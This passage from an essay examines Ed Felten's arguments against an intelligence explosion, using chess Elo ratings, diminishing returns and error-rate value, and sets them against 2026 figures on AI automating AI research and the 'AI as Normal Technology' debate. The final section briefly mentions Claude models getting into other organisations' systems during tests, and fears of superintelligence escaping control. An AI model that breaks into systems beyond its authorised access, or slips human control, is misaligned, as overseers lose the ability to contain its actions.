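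A comment signed by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the cleaning robot paper, disputed the last point. He wrote that long-run human population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent, which means that the doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to 70. He agreed that this could not continue forever, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates rose much further, for example to 100 percent a year. The danger described on page 8 doesn't require infinite growth either, only machines that improve faster than people can respond.

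### Why self-improvement might not be enough

Felten's next post, *Singularity Skepticism 2*, makes a stronger argument. He observed that computing power had increased roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence, which he attributed to diminishing returns. Each doubling of computing power helps researchers find drugs or evaluate treatments, but health improves much more slowly than computers do.

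His main example was chess. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should collect 64 percent of the points, counting a draw as half a point. The standard formula for the stronger player's expected score, with a rating difference of *D*, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 percent, and a player rated 200 points above has an expected score of 76 percent. The ratings of the best chess programs had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had both grown exponentially.

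Felten then asked what would happen if designing AI systems were like chess. In that case, the speed of improvement would depend on the logarithm of the machine's intelligence, which rises very slowly. The table compares his assumption with two others.

| Speed of improvement is proportional to | Speed-up when intelligence rises from 10 to 1,000 | How intelligence grows |
|---|---|---|
| The logarithm of intelligence (Felten's case) | 3 times | Slightly faster than a straight line |
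| Intelligence | 100 times | Exponentially |
| The square of intelligence | 10,000 times | To infinity in a finite time |

Machines design better machines in all three cases, so self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. This is a good answer to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Felten admitted that nobody knows which case is right, but he found diminishing returns "very plausible" and thought the burden of proof was on people who predict an explosion. Some philosophers have since agreed with him. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the hypothesis's leading philosophical defenders rely on growth assumptions they haven't adequately supported.

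### The choice of scale

Readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential improvement. Felten (2018), in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, accepted that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one. He described an alternative rating, "ExpElo," which makes exactly the same predictions but uses the ratio of two ratings rather than the difference between them. At the historical rate of about 50 Elo points a year, a program gains 1,500 points in 30 years. On an ExpElo scale based on the formula above, its rating is multiplied by

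10^(1,500/400) ≈ 5,600,

and doubles about every 2.4 years. The games are the same on both scales.

Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the U.S. Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. These are good reasons to use it for ranking chess players, but they don't show that a step of 100 points always has the same value for some other purpose, such as designing a better machine. One reader, Sami Liedes, thought chess results only put players in order and that any numbers assigned to them are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess," but thought error rates were a natural measure for other tasks.

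The same problem affects measures of AI in 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Someone who saw only one of these graphs could easily misjudge whether an intelligence explosion was under way. Good's argument depends on how much faster a better AI system makes the next one arrive, which neither graph measures.

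Felten also thought chess programs would soon stop improving, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, a player who makes one mistake in every two games draws the games without mistakes and at worst loses the others. She therefore gets at least a quarter of the points, which puts her rating less than 200 points below her opponent's. Felten cited research that put the rating for perfect play at around 3,600, with the best programs at 3,400 to 3,500.

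But chess also shows that machines can far surpass people without an intelligence explosion. The best human players were rated about 2,850 at the time. If the two sets of ratings are comparable, such a player should score only about 4 percent of the points against a program rated 3,400. Slow, linear progress towards a fixed limit was enough to produce this gap. If other abilities improved this way, people would have more time to prepare, but they would still have to deal with machines far more capable than themselves.

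Another reader, Michael Morehouse, asked what happens when a machine stops getting better and people make more copies of it. Felten replied that nobody wants endless chess machines and that they would change little about human life. The reply works for chess, but a company with software that excelled at AI research would have an obvious reason to run thousands of copies.

### The value of fewer errors

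In the last post, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten turned from intelligence to its usefulness. He imagined a task such as recognising faces, where people make mistakes at a constant rate and an AI system's error rate keeps falling exponentially. The system adds nothing until it is better than people. If people are wrong 10 percent of the time and the system's error rate halves every two years, the system will be wrong 5 percent of the time two years after it draws level with people, and 2.5 percent after four. By then it provides three-quarters of all the value it can ever add. Later progress adds little, so over a long period a graph of its value looks like a single step.

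In the model, all mistakes are equally serious. This may be reasonable for labelling photographs, but for a system that controls a power grid, one rare error could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. Felten acknowledged that the model was incomplete, since doing one task better may make other tasks easier. One reader pointed out that a sudden improvement in AI across most kinds of human work would itself change human life forever, which was how Felten had defined the Singularity in his first post.

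Felten promised to discuss next how different AI tasks are connected. The objection depended on this question, but the list of his later writing for the blog includes no fifth post. In a lecture that same month at Santa Clara University, he proposed "multiplicity" as an alternative to the singularity. Elaine Chou, a law student who attended, described it as a gradual transition in which people and machines achieve more together than either could alone.

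### AI research by AI in 2026

In 2018, Felten could only guess how much AI would help to design AI, but developers now publish figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern," but people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

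These figures show that AI is doing more of the work, but they don't show that progress is faster. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the steps in a project instantly and people did the rest, one after another, at their usual speed. The project would take 74 percent as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. The human steps would limit the speed, much as Felten's argument about diminishing returns would suggest. But if AI did 90 percent of the steps, the project would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, a hundred times. So a small effect today could become a very large one later if AI can take over the steps that are hardest to automate.

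Cunningham and others concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough." This supports Felten for now, but the finding covers only the present. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, also published a paper on the subject that month with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Smith had described Bostrom's supporters as outsiders to AI, but that description doesn't fit this group. Their standing doesn't prove that an explosion is coming, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding of the technology.

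### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known current version of the skeptical view of policy. Both worked at Princeton, where Felten had taught, and Narayanan had written with Felten about data security. They accept that AI could transform the economy, but argue that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate steps. The last two are slow, they argue, because hospitals, courts and companies have to change how they work and, in dangerous settings, need evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it.

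Narayanan and Kapoor give skeptics a better argument than the Committee's, which depended on General AI being decades away. They can accept rapid progress in the laboratory and still expect its effects to take decades. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if the controls failed.

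Narayanan and Kapoor's position also conflicts with the report's claim that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape control may think that restricting access to powerful models is essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it would do harm. The two camps found many measures that both could support, but the right policy on access depends on whether the fears are justified.

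The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often adopt AI without waiting for institutions, and that many doctors were already using general-purpose chatbots at work. Some dangers also don't require wide adoption. The Claude models that got into other organisations' systems did so during tests, and a company can use AI to design its next model without having any customers for it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that even AI researchers eventually have to test their ideas in the outside world, where experiments take time and people have to cooperate. How much this slows progress depends on how far a company can improve its models using only its own computers.
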